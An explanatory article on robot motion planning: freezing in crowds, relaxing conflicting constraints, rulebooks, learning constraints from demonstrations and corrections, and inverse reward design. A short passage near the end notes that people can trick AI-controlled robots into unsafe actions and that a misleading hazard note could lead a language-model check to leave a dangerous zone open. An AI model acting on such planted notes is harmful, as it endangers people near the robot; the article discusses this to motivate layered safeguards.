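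Robots can get stuck behind people in the same way. In *MPPI Planning with Gaussian-Based Human Cost Function for Social Navigation* (2026), a robot that predicted how pedestrians would move had no collisions in 300 trials. But it ran out of time in 7% of trials in sparse crowds and 59% in dense ones, because it tended to wait for people to move out of the way. A simpler planner that used only people's current positions succeeded in 78% of trials in sparse crowds and 18% in dense ones, where most of its failures were collisions.

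### The freezing robot problem

Once a robot's surroundings become complex enough, as in a dense crowd, its planner may classify every path forward as unsafe. Trautman and Krause (2010) call this the freezing robot problem in *Unfreezing the robot*.

Suppose a person 0.4 m wide is walking down the middle of a corridor 4 m wide, towards a robot 0.6 m wide. There is 1.8 m of free floor on each side of the person, three times what the robot needs. But if the planner assumes the person may step sideways at up to 1 m/s, it must allow for them blocking either side within about 1.2 s. If the robot and the person will meet in two seconds, the planner has to rule out both sides. *Getting Robots Unfrozen and Unlost in Dense Pedestrian Crowds* (2018) explains that with several people, such cautious predictions can together rule out every path.

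Better predictions of each person's path don't fully solve the problem. In a later thesis, *Robot Navigation in Dense Crowds*, Trautman (2013) argues that a robot can freeze even if it knows exactly where each person is going. When people walk shoulder to shoulder, there may be no gap between their paths, although they would make room for a robot that kept moving. The planner therefore has to model how people respond to the robot.

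Trautman tested robot planners in 488 runs in a busy dining hall at the California Institute of Technology. At close to one person per square metre, the best cooperative planner performed about as well as people steering the robot by remote control. A planner that ignored cooperation behaved unsafely more than three times as often. One reason is that a robot that can't find a path may take drastic evasive action instead of stopping. In one run, the robot hit a wall while making way for people.

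But relying on cooperation carries some risk that a person won't step aside. *Learning Reachability-Based Safety Representations for Real-Time Robot Navigation* (2026) notes that behaviour outside the planner's model can invalidate its collision constraints. Planning for the worst case avoids this as long as the assumed limits on people's movement hold, but it is a known cause of freezing.

*Frozone* (2020) instead steers the robot away from areas where pedestrians are likely to trap it. It is meant for crowds of up to one person per square metre, and the paper says freezing is hard to avoid completely in denser crowds unless people cooperate. According to the survey *Motion Planning in Dynamic Environments* (2026), methods of this kind still depend on reliable predictions.

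### When stopping is dangerous

A robot that freezes in a dining hall is mostly a nuisance, but a car that stops in a motorway lane can cause a crash. Suppose a driver travelling at 30 m/s (108 km/h) first sees the stopped car from 70 m away, when the vehicle in front changes lanes. If the driver reacts in one second and brakes at 8 m/s², they need 86 m to stop and hit the car at about 16 m/s. A constraint that only forbids the car from driving into things would allow it to stop there, because the other driver runs into it.

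Wongpiromsarn and colleagues describe a driverless car that could get stuck in an intersection. The car had to make a sharp turn next to a concrete barrier, but its steering controller limited how quickly the steering angle could change at low speed. When the car drifted off its path towards the barrier, the safety system braked, which tightened the steering limit further. The car could then repeatedly start and stop in the middle of the intersection. Each component worked as designed, and the fault lay in the choice of a few parameters.

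### One conflict, four responses

Suppose the Singapore lane is 4.5 m wide, the parked car takes up 1.9 m of it and the driverless car is 1.8 m wide. Passing with a 1 m gap requires 4.7 m, 0.2 m more than the lane's width. Waiting behind the parked car would satisfy both rules, but if the driverless car must also get past, no plan is feasible.

| Response | Gap to parked car | Distance across the line |
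|---|---|---|
| Refuse and report | the car waits | 0 m |
| Backup manoeuvre: brake to a stop | the car waits | 0 m |
| Slack with proportional penalties, higher for the gap | 1.0 m | 0.2 m |
| Slack with equal squared penalties | 0.9 m | 0.1 m |
| Relax the line before the gap | 1.0 m | 0.2 m |
| Relax the gap before the line | 0.8 m | 0 m |

If the planner returns no plan and reports the failure, the car stops and requests instructions from an operator. This assumes that the car can wait there safely and that somebody will respond.

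A backup manoeuvre doesn't depend on an operator, but it has to be safe when the car needs it. It also leaves the car behind the parked car, so it prevents a crash without resolving the conflict. Guo and colleagues don't assume a safe backup always exists. Their planner treats the margins around pedestrians as penalties, so the solver can still return a plan when the margins block every path. The planner then checks that plan against the full margins. If the plan fails, the planner checks alternatives such as holding position, slowing down or braking in a turn. If none passes, it brakes anyway and records that it couldn't certify the action.

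They prove that the long-run share of steps in which the robot is too close to someone is at most the sum of a chosen rate and the share in which it lost track of a pedestrian or had no certified action. If the chosen rate is 10% and the robot never loses track of a pedestrian but has no certified action in 30% of steps, the proof guarantees only that it will be too close in at most 40%.

A slack variable is an amount by which the planner may miss a constraint, at a price. Write δ₁ for the shortfall in the gap and δ₂ for the distance across the line. The planner solves:

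minimise J + p₁δ₁ + p₂δ₂ subject to gap ≥ 1 − δ₁, distance across the line ≤ δ₂, and δ₁, δ₂ ≥ 0

Getting past requires the two rule violations, δ₁ and δ₂, to total at least 0.2. If travel costs are equal, a planner with linear penalties breaks only the rule with the lower penalty weight. With squared penalties, it splits the violation so that δ₁ = 0.2p₂/(p₁ + p₂), where p₁ and p₂ are the weights, and equal weights lead it to break both rules by 0.1. Using slack therefore relies on the designer choosing the right weights and penalty shape, which is the weighting problem that hard constraints were supposed to avoid.

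*Rule-based Optimal Control for Autonomous Driving* (Xiao, Mehdipour and colleagues, 2021) relaxes constraints in a fixed order. The planner first tries to satisfy every rule. If it can't, it relaxes the lowest-priority group, then the next group alone, then both together, and so on up the ranking. It gives the relaxed rules slack variables with squared penalties and keeps the others as hard constraints. With n groups there are 2ⁿ combinations of groups to relax, or 4,096 for 12 groups, but the planner stops at the first one that makes the problem feasible.

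A fixed order works well only if the same priorities are right in every situation. Suppose the planner ranks avoiding collisions first, then getting past, then keeping the gap, then not crossing the line. If a car is coming the other way, crossing the line would cause a collision, so the planner relaxes the gap rule and passes with a gap of only 0.8 m. Waiting ten seconds for the other car to pass would have preserved the full gap, but the planner waits only if relaxing the two lower rules doesn't work.

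### Rulebooks

Censi and colleagues, who worked at the self-driving company nuTonomy, rank whole outcomes instead of deciding which constraints to drop. An outcome includes the movements of everyone involved, not just the car's. A rule is a function r that gives each outcome a violation score of zero or more, where zero means full compliance.

The choice of score matters most when the car has to break the rule. If a speed rule gives 0 to an outcome that stays below 45 km/h and 1 to any other, slowing down after breaking the limit doesn't improve the score. Censi and colleagues suggest scoring the time spent above the limit, possibly multiplied by the largest excess. For collisions with people, they suggest the kinetic energy transferred to human bodies, so a car that can't avoid hitting someone will still brake as hard as it can.

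A rulebook is a finite set of rules with a ranking that can be partial. It can place one rule above another, rank them equally or leave them unranked. Outcome a is at least as good as outcome b when:

for every rule r with r(a) > r(b), there is a higher-ranked rule r′ with r′(a) < r′(b)

In the Singapore lane, suppose the developers rank getting past above both the gap and the line, but don't rank those two against each other. Passing with a gap of 0.8 m and passing by crossing the line by 0.2 m are then both better than waiting, but neither is better than the other. The developers can choose either, or add a priority between the gap and the line. They can also merge equally ranked rules or add a rule at the bottom without reversing any strict preference between outcomes that the rulebook already expresses, though adding a rule higher up can reverse one.

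Rulebooks have "no concept of infeasibility". Censi and colleagues argue that the car must choose the least bad outcome even when every available one is terrible. In their experiment with the two approaching vehicles, the car swerved into the opposite lane when the rulebook treated all collisions alike, because this gave it more distance to brake. When collisions that would be the car's fault ranked higher, it stayed in its lane and hit the wrong-way vehicle at a higher speed. They say that engineers shouldn't make such choices alone, and that priorities concerning safety and liability belong in regulations that follow public debate.

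### The case for limits that are never relaxed

A report that no feasible plan exists can be a useful warning. The cause may be a false detection or a bad prediction, and if the planner responds by relaxing a correct rule, the robot breaks that rule because of an error. The planner may also have missed a feasible plan, since most planners can't check every possible plan. A safety proof for a constraint no longer applies if the software can suspend that constraint.

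A limit that the planner never relaxes is useful only if the robot can always meet it. Kiemel and Kröger showed that this is possible for limits on a robot arm's own joints. A car on a road with other drivers can't always avoid a collision, so its designers also need to decide what it should do when it can't meet a constraint. Xiao and colleagues keep the vehicle's physical limits hard but let the planner relax any traffic rule if necessary.

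Halder, Kiltz and colleagues (2026), in *Lexicographic Minimum-Violation Motion Planning using Signal Temporal Logic*, propose a further safeguard. Their system first tries an ordinary planner, and possibly a program that repairs its plans. If these fail to satisfy every rule, the system looks for a plan that breaks the rules as little as possible. Because this plan breaks a rule by design, they recommend that a safety operator or an automatic checker approve it before the car follows it. Without approval, the car carries out a fail-safe manoeuvre that at least avoids a collision. This requires such a manoeuvre to exist, and an operator may not have time to respond in an emergency.

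### Turning a ranking into a single number

Halder and colleagues write their rules in signal temporal logic, a formal language for timed conditions such as "always stay in the lane" or "eventually return to it". A formula turns each rule into a number that is negative when a trajectory breaks the rule. Their version accounts for both the size and the duration of the violation.

One approach is to rank the rules strictly and round each violation to a level, with level 0 reserved for full compliance. Without rounding, the planner would be far too sensitive to small differences. It would choose a trajectory that scores 3.005 for violating the higher rule and 100 for the lower one over a trajectory that scores 3.006 and 2.

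In one example, collisions have levels 0 to 1, lack of progress 0 to 6 and leaving the lane 0 to 3. These need one, three and two binary digits, so the planner can combine them into a single cost:

cost = 32 × collision + 4 × progress + lane

A trajectory that makes good progress but leaves the lane slightly has levels 0, 1 and 1, and a cost of 5. One that stays behind a broken-down car has levels 0, 5 and 0, and a cost of 20. One that collides has levels 1, 4 and 0, and a cost of 48. The cost of breaking lower rules can never add up to the cost of one level of a higher rule, just as the last two digits of a decimal number can't reach a hundred. These fixed weights therefore reproduce the ranking of the rounded scores, whereas the certified weights in Hajieghrary and colleagues' planner soon stopped being valid.

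The planner searches for the lowest cost by sampling command sequences over 20 rounds, starting with 1,000 per round and gradually narrowing the search. Halder and colleagues tested it with 12 rules on 1,750 simulated traffic scenarios and compared it with optimising the rules one at a time in order of rank. The planner took 0.38 s per plan on average, while the one-at-a-time method took 4.9 s. When both methods found a plan, the quality was almost identical.

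The one-at-a-time method found no feasible plan in 51.3% of the scenarios. Each stage only requires the planner to do at least as well on the higher rules as in the previous stage, so that stage's plan is always feasible. The failures therefore came from the sampling and don't show that the rules conflicted.

The comparison measures computing time and the planner's own cost, not crashes on a road. Planning also takes 0.38 s, longer than the simulation's 0.2 s time step, so the method would need to be faster to update its plan at every step.

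### What a strict ranking costs

Rounding reduces the effect of tiny differences but doesn't eliminate it, because two almost equal violations can still round to different levels. Suppose arriving on time ranks above staying in the lane. The robot can then choose a plan that arrives 0.1 s earlier because its lateness rounds to a lower level, even if that plan spends ten seconds across the line.

Large differences within a level don't count. In the 1,750 scenarios, Halder and colleagues scored collisions only as yes or no, although they note that other scales are possible. With this score, reducing the speed of an unavoidable collision doesn't improve a plan's ranking unless a lower rule happens to reward it. Designers still have to choose the boundaries between levels, even though they no longer have to choose weights.

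Strict rankings are also hard to optimise. Penlington, Zanardi and colleagues (2024), in *Lexicographic Descent*, explain that a planner optimising one rule at a time can settle on a plan that is bad for the lower-ranked rules before it reaches them. Their method keeps all the rules in a weighted sum and gradually reduces the weights of the lower-ranked ones during the search. On 150 recorded driving scenarios, the two methods tied in 117. In two others, the one-at-a-time planner left the road and stopped.

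They also tested 15 versions of a traffic jam, with arriving on time ranked above staying in the lane. Their planner moved into the free lane in 14 versions, and its result ranked higher than the one-at-a-time planner's in 13. But averaged over all 15, it violated the two highest rules (avoiding collisions and staying on the correct carriageway) more than the one-at-a-time planner did. In one version, a vehicle cutting in pushed it onto the shoulder.

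Even a perfect optimiser can't correct a ranking that doesn't match what the designer wants, such as the one behind Waymo's school-bus recall. The right ranking can also depend on the road. Ranking the gap above the double line makes sense on a straight, empty road, but before a blind bend the line protects drivers from oncoming cars they can't see. Putting a no-collision rule at the top won't keep the car on its side of the line there if the planner doesn't predict a collision with a car it can't detect.

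## Can a robot learn, or guard against, what its designers left out?

A robot can learn some missing constraints from people's behaviour, from their corrections, or from documents such as work schedules. It can learn a constraint this way only if someone already acts on it or has written it down, and if the robot can measure the quantity involved. A robot can also plan as if its cost function were incomplete and avoid anything unfamiliar. This works only if the robot notices that something is new, and it also makes the robot avoid harmless things.

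### A nurse who takes the long way round

Inverse constraint learning infers constraints from demonstrations, assuming that the demonstrator obeyed them. If the demonstrator passes up a path that is better under the cost function, a constraint may forbid that path. The method needs only examples of safe behaviour, whereas Low and colleagues' method for learning lane rules also needs drives that people have labelled unacceptable.

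Suppose a hospital corridor between a lift and a ward has three stretches, A, B and C, and a robot takes 4 s to cross each one. A detour takes 20 s. A nurse steers the robot by remote control and chooses the detour. If the nurse cares only about travel time, at least one of the three stretches must be off limits, because the corridor would otherwise be 8 s faster.

The nurse's choice fits seven different rules, because the demonstration doesn't reveal whether one stretch is forbidden, or two, or all three, or which ones. If the nurse later steers the robot through A and B to a storeroom, only C could still be forbidden. Even then, the rule could be "never enter C" or "never enter C during visiting hours", and the robot would need more trips to tell them apart.

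The inference also depends on what the robot assumes about the nurse's cost function. Suppose nothing forbids C, but a patient's bed stands there, and the nurse counts each second near the patient as 3 s of extra travel. The direct path then costs 12 + 3 × 4 = 24 and the detour costs 20, so the nurse takes the detour as an ordinary trade-off. A robot that assumes the nurse cares only about time will wrongly infer that C is forbidden. On a day when the detour takes 30 s, the nurse would go straight through C, but the robot would still take the detour.

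The opposite mistake is more dangerous. Suppose C really is off limits and the nurse cares only about time, but the robot assumes that the nurse dislikes being near patients. Under that assumption the detour already has the lower cost, so the robot learns no constraint from it. When the detour takes 30 s, the robot drives through C.

### When the robot isn't sure of the cost function

Chou, Ozay and Berenson (2020), in *Learning Constraints from Locally-Optimal Demonstrations under Cost Function Uncertainty*, treat the demonstrator's weights as unknown too. They assume that no small permitted change to the demonstrated path would lower its cost. If a path bends and straightening it would save time, a constraint must be blocking that change. With one unknown constraint, and leaving out similar terms for the dynamics and other known limits, the condition is:

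∇J(τ, w) + λ∇g(τ, θ) = 0, with g(τ, θ) ≤ 0, λ ≥ 0 and λg(τ, θ) = 0

Here τ is the demonstration, J is its cost with unknown weights w, and g is the constraint with unknown parameters θ, such as the edges of a forbidden box. ∇ gives the direction of steepest increase. The multiplier λ can be positive only where the path touches the constraint, so a demonstration that stays well clear of a hazard gives little information about that hazard.

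To classify a point, the algorithm assumes that the point is safe and looks for values of w and θ that fit all the demonstrations. If none exist, the point must be unsafe. The algorithm then tests the opposite assumption the same way, and if both assumptions fit, the point remains uncertain. Chou and colleagues prove that the algorithm never mislabels a point if the demonstrations meet the condition above, the true constraint has the assumed form, and the true cost function is among the candidates.

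How much the robot can learn depends on which behaviours the candidate cost functions could explain. In one test, the cost function had only two weights, but they could be negative, so the demonstrator might have wanted the longest path. That would explain the bends in the demonstrated path without any obstacle, and the algorithm learned nothing. Another cost function had 20 weights, all positive, so every candidate assigned lower costs to shorter movements, and the algorithm recovered the obstacle exactly.

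They also tested the method on a simulated robot bartender, using five imperfect demonstrations that people gave in virtual reality. The task had 15 unknown constraint parameters, including the edges of the bar and how close the arm could come to a customer. The algorithm recovered all the safe and unsafe regions, although the proof doesn't cover imperfect demonstrations. An earlier method, which treats every path with a lower cost than the demonstration as unsafe, failed to learn that the bar top and the cabinet were obstacles.

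Uncertain weights don't make up for a missing term, however. If none of the candidate cost functions includes closeness to patients, the robot will still mistake the nurse's preference for a ban.

### Planning with seven possible rules

A robot that avoids everything its demonstrations leave uncertain may have no route at all. After the nurse's first trip, for example, it would avoid A, B and C, since any of them might be off limits. Chou, Ozay and Berenson (2020), in *Uncertainty-Aware Constraint Learning for Adaptive Safe Motion Planning from Demonstrations*, instead give each possible constraint a probability and plan with all of them.

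If the seven rules are equally likely, A is allowed under three of them, so crossing it is safe with probability 3/7. Crossing both A and B is safe only if C alone is off limits, which has probability 1/7. The planner can require a minimum probability of safety, look for the safest path, or trade safety against cost. As the robot moves, it discards rules that its sensors contradict. If it finds that A is allowed, three rules remain, and the probability that both A and B are allowed rises from 1/7 to 1/3.

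Chou and colleagues tested this on a simulated quadrotor that carried an unknown weight past an obstacle of uncertain size. The quadrotor had one demonstration and too little time to take a route that was safe under every possible constraint. Their planner averaged 0.54 violations of the true constraints per run. A planner that enforced as many randomly drawn constraints as it could averaged 1.30, and one that avoided only regions known to be unsafe and replanned after each violation averaged 9.10. They drew the true constraints from the same set their planner considered, so the test doesn't show what happens when the true constraints are outside that set.

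In one test, a robot arm had learned about a shelf from two demonstrations, then bumped into a box that neither had revealed. No single rectangular obstacle could explain both the demonstrations and the contact, so the software added a second one and planned a wider path. The software detected the missing constraint only through a collision, which is acceptable when a slow arm hits a sturdy box but not when it hits a person.

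### Why a learned constraint may not suit another robot

*Your Learned Constraint is Secretly a Backward Reachable Tube* (Qadri, Swamy and colleagues, 2025) shows that inverse constraint learning, when it works perfectly, recovers a backward reachable tube. This is the set of all states from which failure is inevitable, or everything outside the viability kernel, and it is usually larger than the set of failure states itself.

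A careful driver of the earlier robot, which brakes at 1 m/s², never goes within 2 m of the wall at 2 m/s. The driver's demonstrations would look the same whether the rule was "never touch the wall" or "never be unable to stop before the wall". The proof shows that the two rules have exactly the same optimal policies.

Qadri and colleagues then consider a common way of learning the constraint. The algorithm trains a robot without any constraint and compares how often the robot and the demonstrator visit each state s. The learned danger score is:

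c(s) = ln(robot's visits to s / demonstrator's visits to s)

The demonstrator never visits a doomed state, so the score there is infinite. The proof assumes that the demonstrator visits all other states at least occasionally, so their scores are finite. Real demonstrators don't visit every safe state. If the driver always stayed 5 m from the wall, the formula would also mark many safe states as forbidden.

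The experiment used two simulated cars that had to drive around a circular obstacle while random pushes disturbed them. Both had a base forward speed of 0.6. The agile car could add or subtract up to 1.5, while the other could change its speed by only 0.7 and turned more slowly. A car facing the obstacle might therefore have to cancel its forward speed, which the less agile car could barely do.

The researchers trained an expert driver for each car and collected demonstrations of about 200 trips. They also calculated the doomed states directly, on a grid of eight million cells, and the learned constraints resembled the results. The doomed region was almost the same as the obstacle for the agile car and clearly larger for the less agile one. Qadri and colleagues attribute the remaining errors to places that the demonstrations didn't cover.

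The learned constraint depends on the robot's brakes and steering because the doomed states do. Suppose a designer copies the constraint from a robot that brakes at 1 m/s² to one that brakes at 4 m/s². The second robot needs only 0.5 m to stop from 2 m/s, but the copied constraint keeps it 2 m from obstacles at that speed. The robot is safe but may be unable to use a narrow passage.

Copied in the other direction, the constraint would allow the weaker robot to be 0.5 m from the wall at 2 m/s, which is too close to stop. A planner with a long enough horizon will still brake in time, but a safety filter that treats every allowed state as recoverable will let the robot hit the wall.

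Qadri and colleagues suggest collecting demonstrations from robots with different dynamics and forbidding only the states that all the learned constraints forbid. The result should be closer to the set of actual failure states, but they leave this for future work. For a designer who keeps the same robot, learning the states from which failure is unavoidable is an advantage, because calculating them directly takes so much computation.

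### Learning from a push in the right direction

Demonstrating a whole task well can be difficult, for example with a drone or a seven-jointed arm. *Safe MPC Alignment with Human Directional Feedback* (Xie, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) describes a method in which a person watches the robot and corrects it when it seems about to do something unsafe. It uses only the direction of the correction, such as "left" or "up", so the person doesn't have to judge how far the robot should move.

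The designer supplies a set of features φ, which are measurements of a plan, and the robot learns their weights θ:

g(τ, θ) = φ₀(τ) + θ₁φ₁(τ) + … + θᵣφᵣ(τ) ≤ 0

It starts with a box containing all the weights it considers possible and then repeats these steps:

1. Choose the weights at the centre of the largest ellipsoid that fits inside the remaining region.
2. Plan and move with those weights until the person makes a correction.
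3. Discard all weights for which the correction would make the plan worse, where "worse" combines the task cost with a penalty that rises steeply near the constraint. Also discard weights under which the plan already breaks the constraint, on the assumption that people step in before that happens.

Each test in step 3 rules out all the weights on one side of a flat boundary, so the procedure is called a cutting-plane method. The first boundary always passes through the current weights, because the plan is already optimal for them and no small change would improve it. Choosing weights near the centre of the remaining region therefore always removes a large part of it, whichever way the person pushes. With a single unknown, such as the distance to keep from a person, the procedure halves the remaining range each time.

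With r weights, where r is at least 2, each correction removes at least 1/r of the remaining volume. This gives a maximum number of corrections:

K = ln(V_target / V_start) / ln(1 − 1/r), rounded up

V_start is the volume of the initial box and V_target is the volume of a ball of acceptable weights. For a simulated pendulum with two unknown weights, the formula gives a maximum of 16 corrections. (The paper's figure of 17.28 leaves out a factor of π.) The method needed about 12 on average, compared with 240 for a method that also used the size of each correction. For a two-jointed arm with five unknown weights, the maximum is 69, and the method needed 25 to 30.

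Xie and colleagues then recruited 15 people from Arizona State University. In two simulated games, the participants used a keyboard to guide a drone through a gate and a robot arm through a slot. Afterwards, they pushed a real robot arm that had to pour water into a sink while moving past it.

| Task | Trials per person | Success rate | Corrections in successful trials |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated drone | 10 | 89.3% | 15.7 |
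| Simulated arm | 10 | 89.3% | 16.5 |
| Real arm pouring water | 5 | 84.0% | 6.9 |

These are good results for so few corrections, though the study didn't compare the method with any other way of teaching the robot. Most failures came from mistaken corrections. The method never restores discarded weights, so one wrong push can permanently rule out the correct constraint. In one failed trial, the participant pushed the drone up at the start when it needed to go down, and couldn't fix this later.

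The drone also learned only part of the gate. All its targets were above the gate, so it kept approaching the top edge and people corrected it there. The learned constraint matched that edge but not the bottom one, and Xie and colleagues expect the drone to fail if a new target is below the gate.

The method can detect some failures, such as when the right weights are outside the initial box, because the remaining region then shrinks towards the edge of the box. But the theory assumes that some combination of the designer's features expresses what the person wants. If a robot's only features are positions on a map and someone keeps pushing it away from a wet floor, it can learn to avoid that spot, but not wet floors in general.

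### Constraints from drawings and schedules

People have often already written a constraint down, but not in a form a planner can use. The construction-site planner described earlier, by Ali Pour and colleagues, takes its zones from building drawings and work schedules. The schedule, originally a spreadsheet, lists the activity in each room, its hours, notes about hazards, and a label marking the zone as hard or soft. When the robot receives a task, the planner applies the zones active at that time.

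The language model's four safety rules for soft zones are based on US construction regulations and cover scaffolding and other temporary structures, unprotected edges, active work areas, and unstable surfaces. The model can change a soft zone to a hard one but not the reverse, so its mistakes can't open an area that the schedule has closed.

In a test of 54 navigation requests, compliance with hard zones fell from 100% to 83.3% without the language model's check and to 53.7% without the schedule. The researchers also gave the model eight soft zones, four of which should have been hard. It classified all eight correctly and made the same decisions in every repeat of the test.

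The notes in those eight cases described the hazards accurately, so the test covers wrong labels but not wrong or missing notes. The system also can't create a zone for work that nobody has scheduled. If a cleaner mops a corridor without recording it, the planner will treat the floor as dry.

A zone can also become active around the robot. In 9 of 89 trials of the schedule, the robot started inside an active hard zone. The planner reported that the task was infeasible, as designed, but a real robot would be left standing in the hazard and would need a separate rule for getting out.

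In *Beyond alignment* (*Science Robotics*, 2026), Robey, Ravichandran and colleagues argue that people can trick AI-controlled robots into unsafe actions. They call for several layers of safeguards that take the robot's situation into account. The construction planner has two such layers, since the search algorithm enforces the hard zones whatever the language model outputs. But a misleading note could still cause the model to leave a dangerous zone soft.

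### Treating the written reward as evidence

The main alternative is to assume that the designer has left something out and plan accordingly. *Inverse Reward Design*, the 2017 paper in which a robot drives into lava, treats the written reward function as good evidence of what the designer wants in the situations the designer had in mind, and as weak evidence in any others.

The method assumes that designers usually write rewards that work well in the environments they consider. If w̃ are the written weights and w the intended ones, then:

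P(w̃ given w) ∝ exp(β w·φ̃)

φ̃ lists how much of each feature the robot would encounter in the design environments if it followed the written reward. It might record 12 cells of dirt, 2 of grass and none of lava. β expresses how good the designer is assumed to be at writing rewards. With no lava in those environments, the lava entry of φ̃ is zero, and the intended weight on lava drops out of the formula. The written reward therefore says nothing about lava, and the robot remains as uncertain about it as before.

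The intended penalty for crossing the wet floor in room B is also unknown. Suppose the robot considers penalties of 0, 3 and 12 seconds equally likely. The hard constraint about people still rules out the direct path.

| Path in room B | Penalty 0 s | Penalty 3 s | Penalty 12 s | Average cost | Worst cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short detour, wet floor | 12 | 15 | 24 | 17 | 24 |
| Long detour, dry floor | 20 | 20 | 20 | 20 | 20 |

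A robot that minimises the average cost crosses the wet floor, but one that minimises the worst-case cost takes the dry route, even without a rule about wet floors. *Inverse Reward Design* uses the worst case for this reason.

The researchers tested the idea in Lavaland, a simulated grid of dirt, grass, lava and target cells. The design map was 70% dirt and 30% grass. The test maps were 5% lava, which the written reward did not cover. The researchers measured how often their robot entered a lava cell and how often a robot that followed the written reward literally did so.

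The cautious planner reliably avoided the lava when the robot could identify each type of terrain. It was also tested with two sensors that gave matching readings across the design map, but one of them wrongly registered lava as a target. The robot went to a target that both sensors registered.

In a harder version, the robot had no lava detector, only 50 numerical readings for each cell. The designer fitted a reward to 1,000 examples of dirt, grass and target cells. The cautious robot still did about as well as in the simple version, because lava produced unfamiliar readings. It did worse when a classifier first sorted every cell into one of the three known types, because the classifier could label lava as a target and hide that it was new. A wet floor that looks dry to the robot's camera would cause the same problem.

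The paper acknowledges that its robot would also avoid good surprises, such as a giant pot of gold. In room B, the robot would take the long detour around a harmless new rug. How cautious it is also depends on what the worst case is measured against. If the reference is staying at the starting point, a very uncertain robot tends not to move at all. The researchers got the best results by comparing each path with typical behaviour on the design map, which was similar to the test maps.

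Computing time was another limitation, because the method has to solve a planning problem for many possible rewards to estimate which intentions fit the written reward. This is manageable on a small grid but much harder for a robot arm.

*Inverse Reward Design* proposed reducing the uncertainty by asking the designer follow-up questions, and later work did this. Liampas (2023), in *Risk-averse Batch Active Inverse Reward Design*, built on a method that repeatedly asks a person which of several reward functions leads to the best behaviour. That method used only one training environment, so it couldn't learn about features that appear after the robot is deployed. Liampas instead has the robot collect the new environments it encounters and ask about them in batches.

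Asking the person questions and retraining after every new environment would take too much computation. Grouping environments into batches reduces the computation, but the person still has to answer each question separately for every environment, so five questions about a batch of ten environments would require 50 answers.

Until it has those answers, the robot relies on cautious planning. Liampas tried the worst-case rule and a milder one that subtracts a multiple of the variance from the average reward. For the wet floor, the average cost is 17 and the variance is 26, so the milder rule chooses the dry route if the multiple is above about 0.12. A designer can therefore adjust the robot's caution, but must choose an additional weight. Liampas reports that the method adapted quickly to new features on a 12 by 12 grid, but that the simple rules still caused "blindness to success", which more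 sophisticated planning might reduce.
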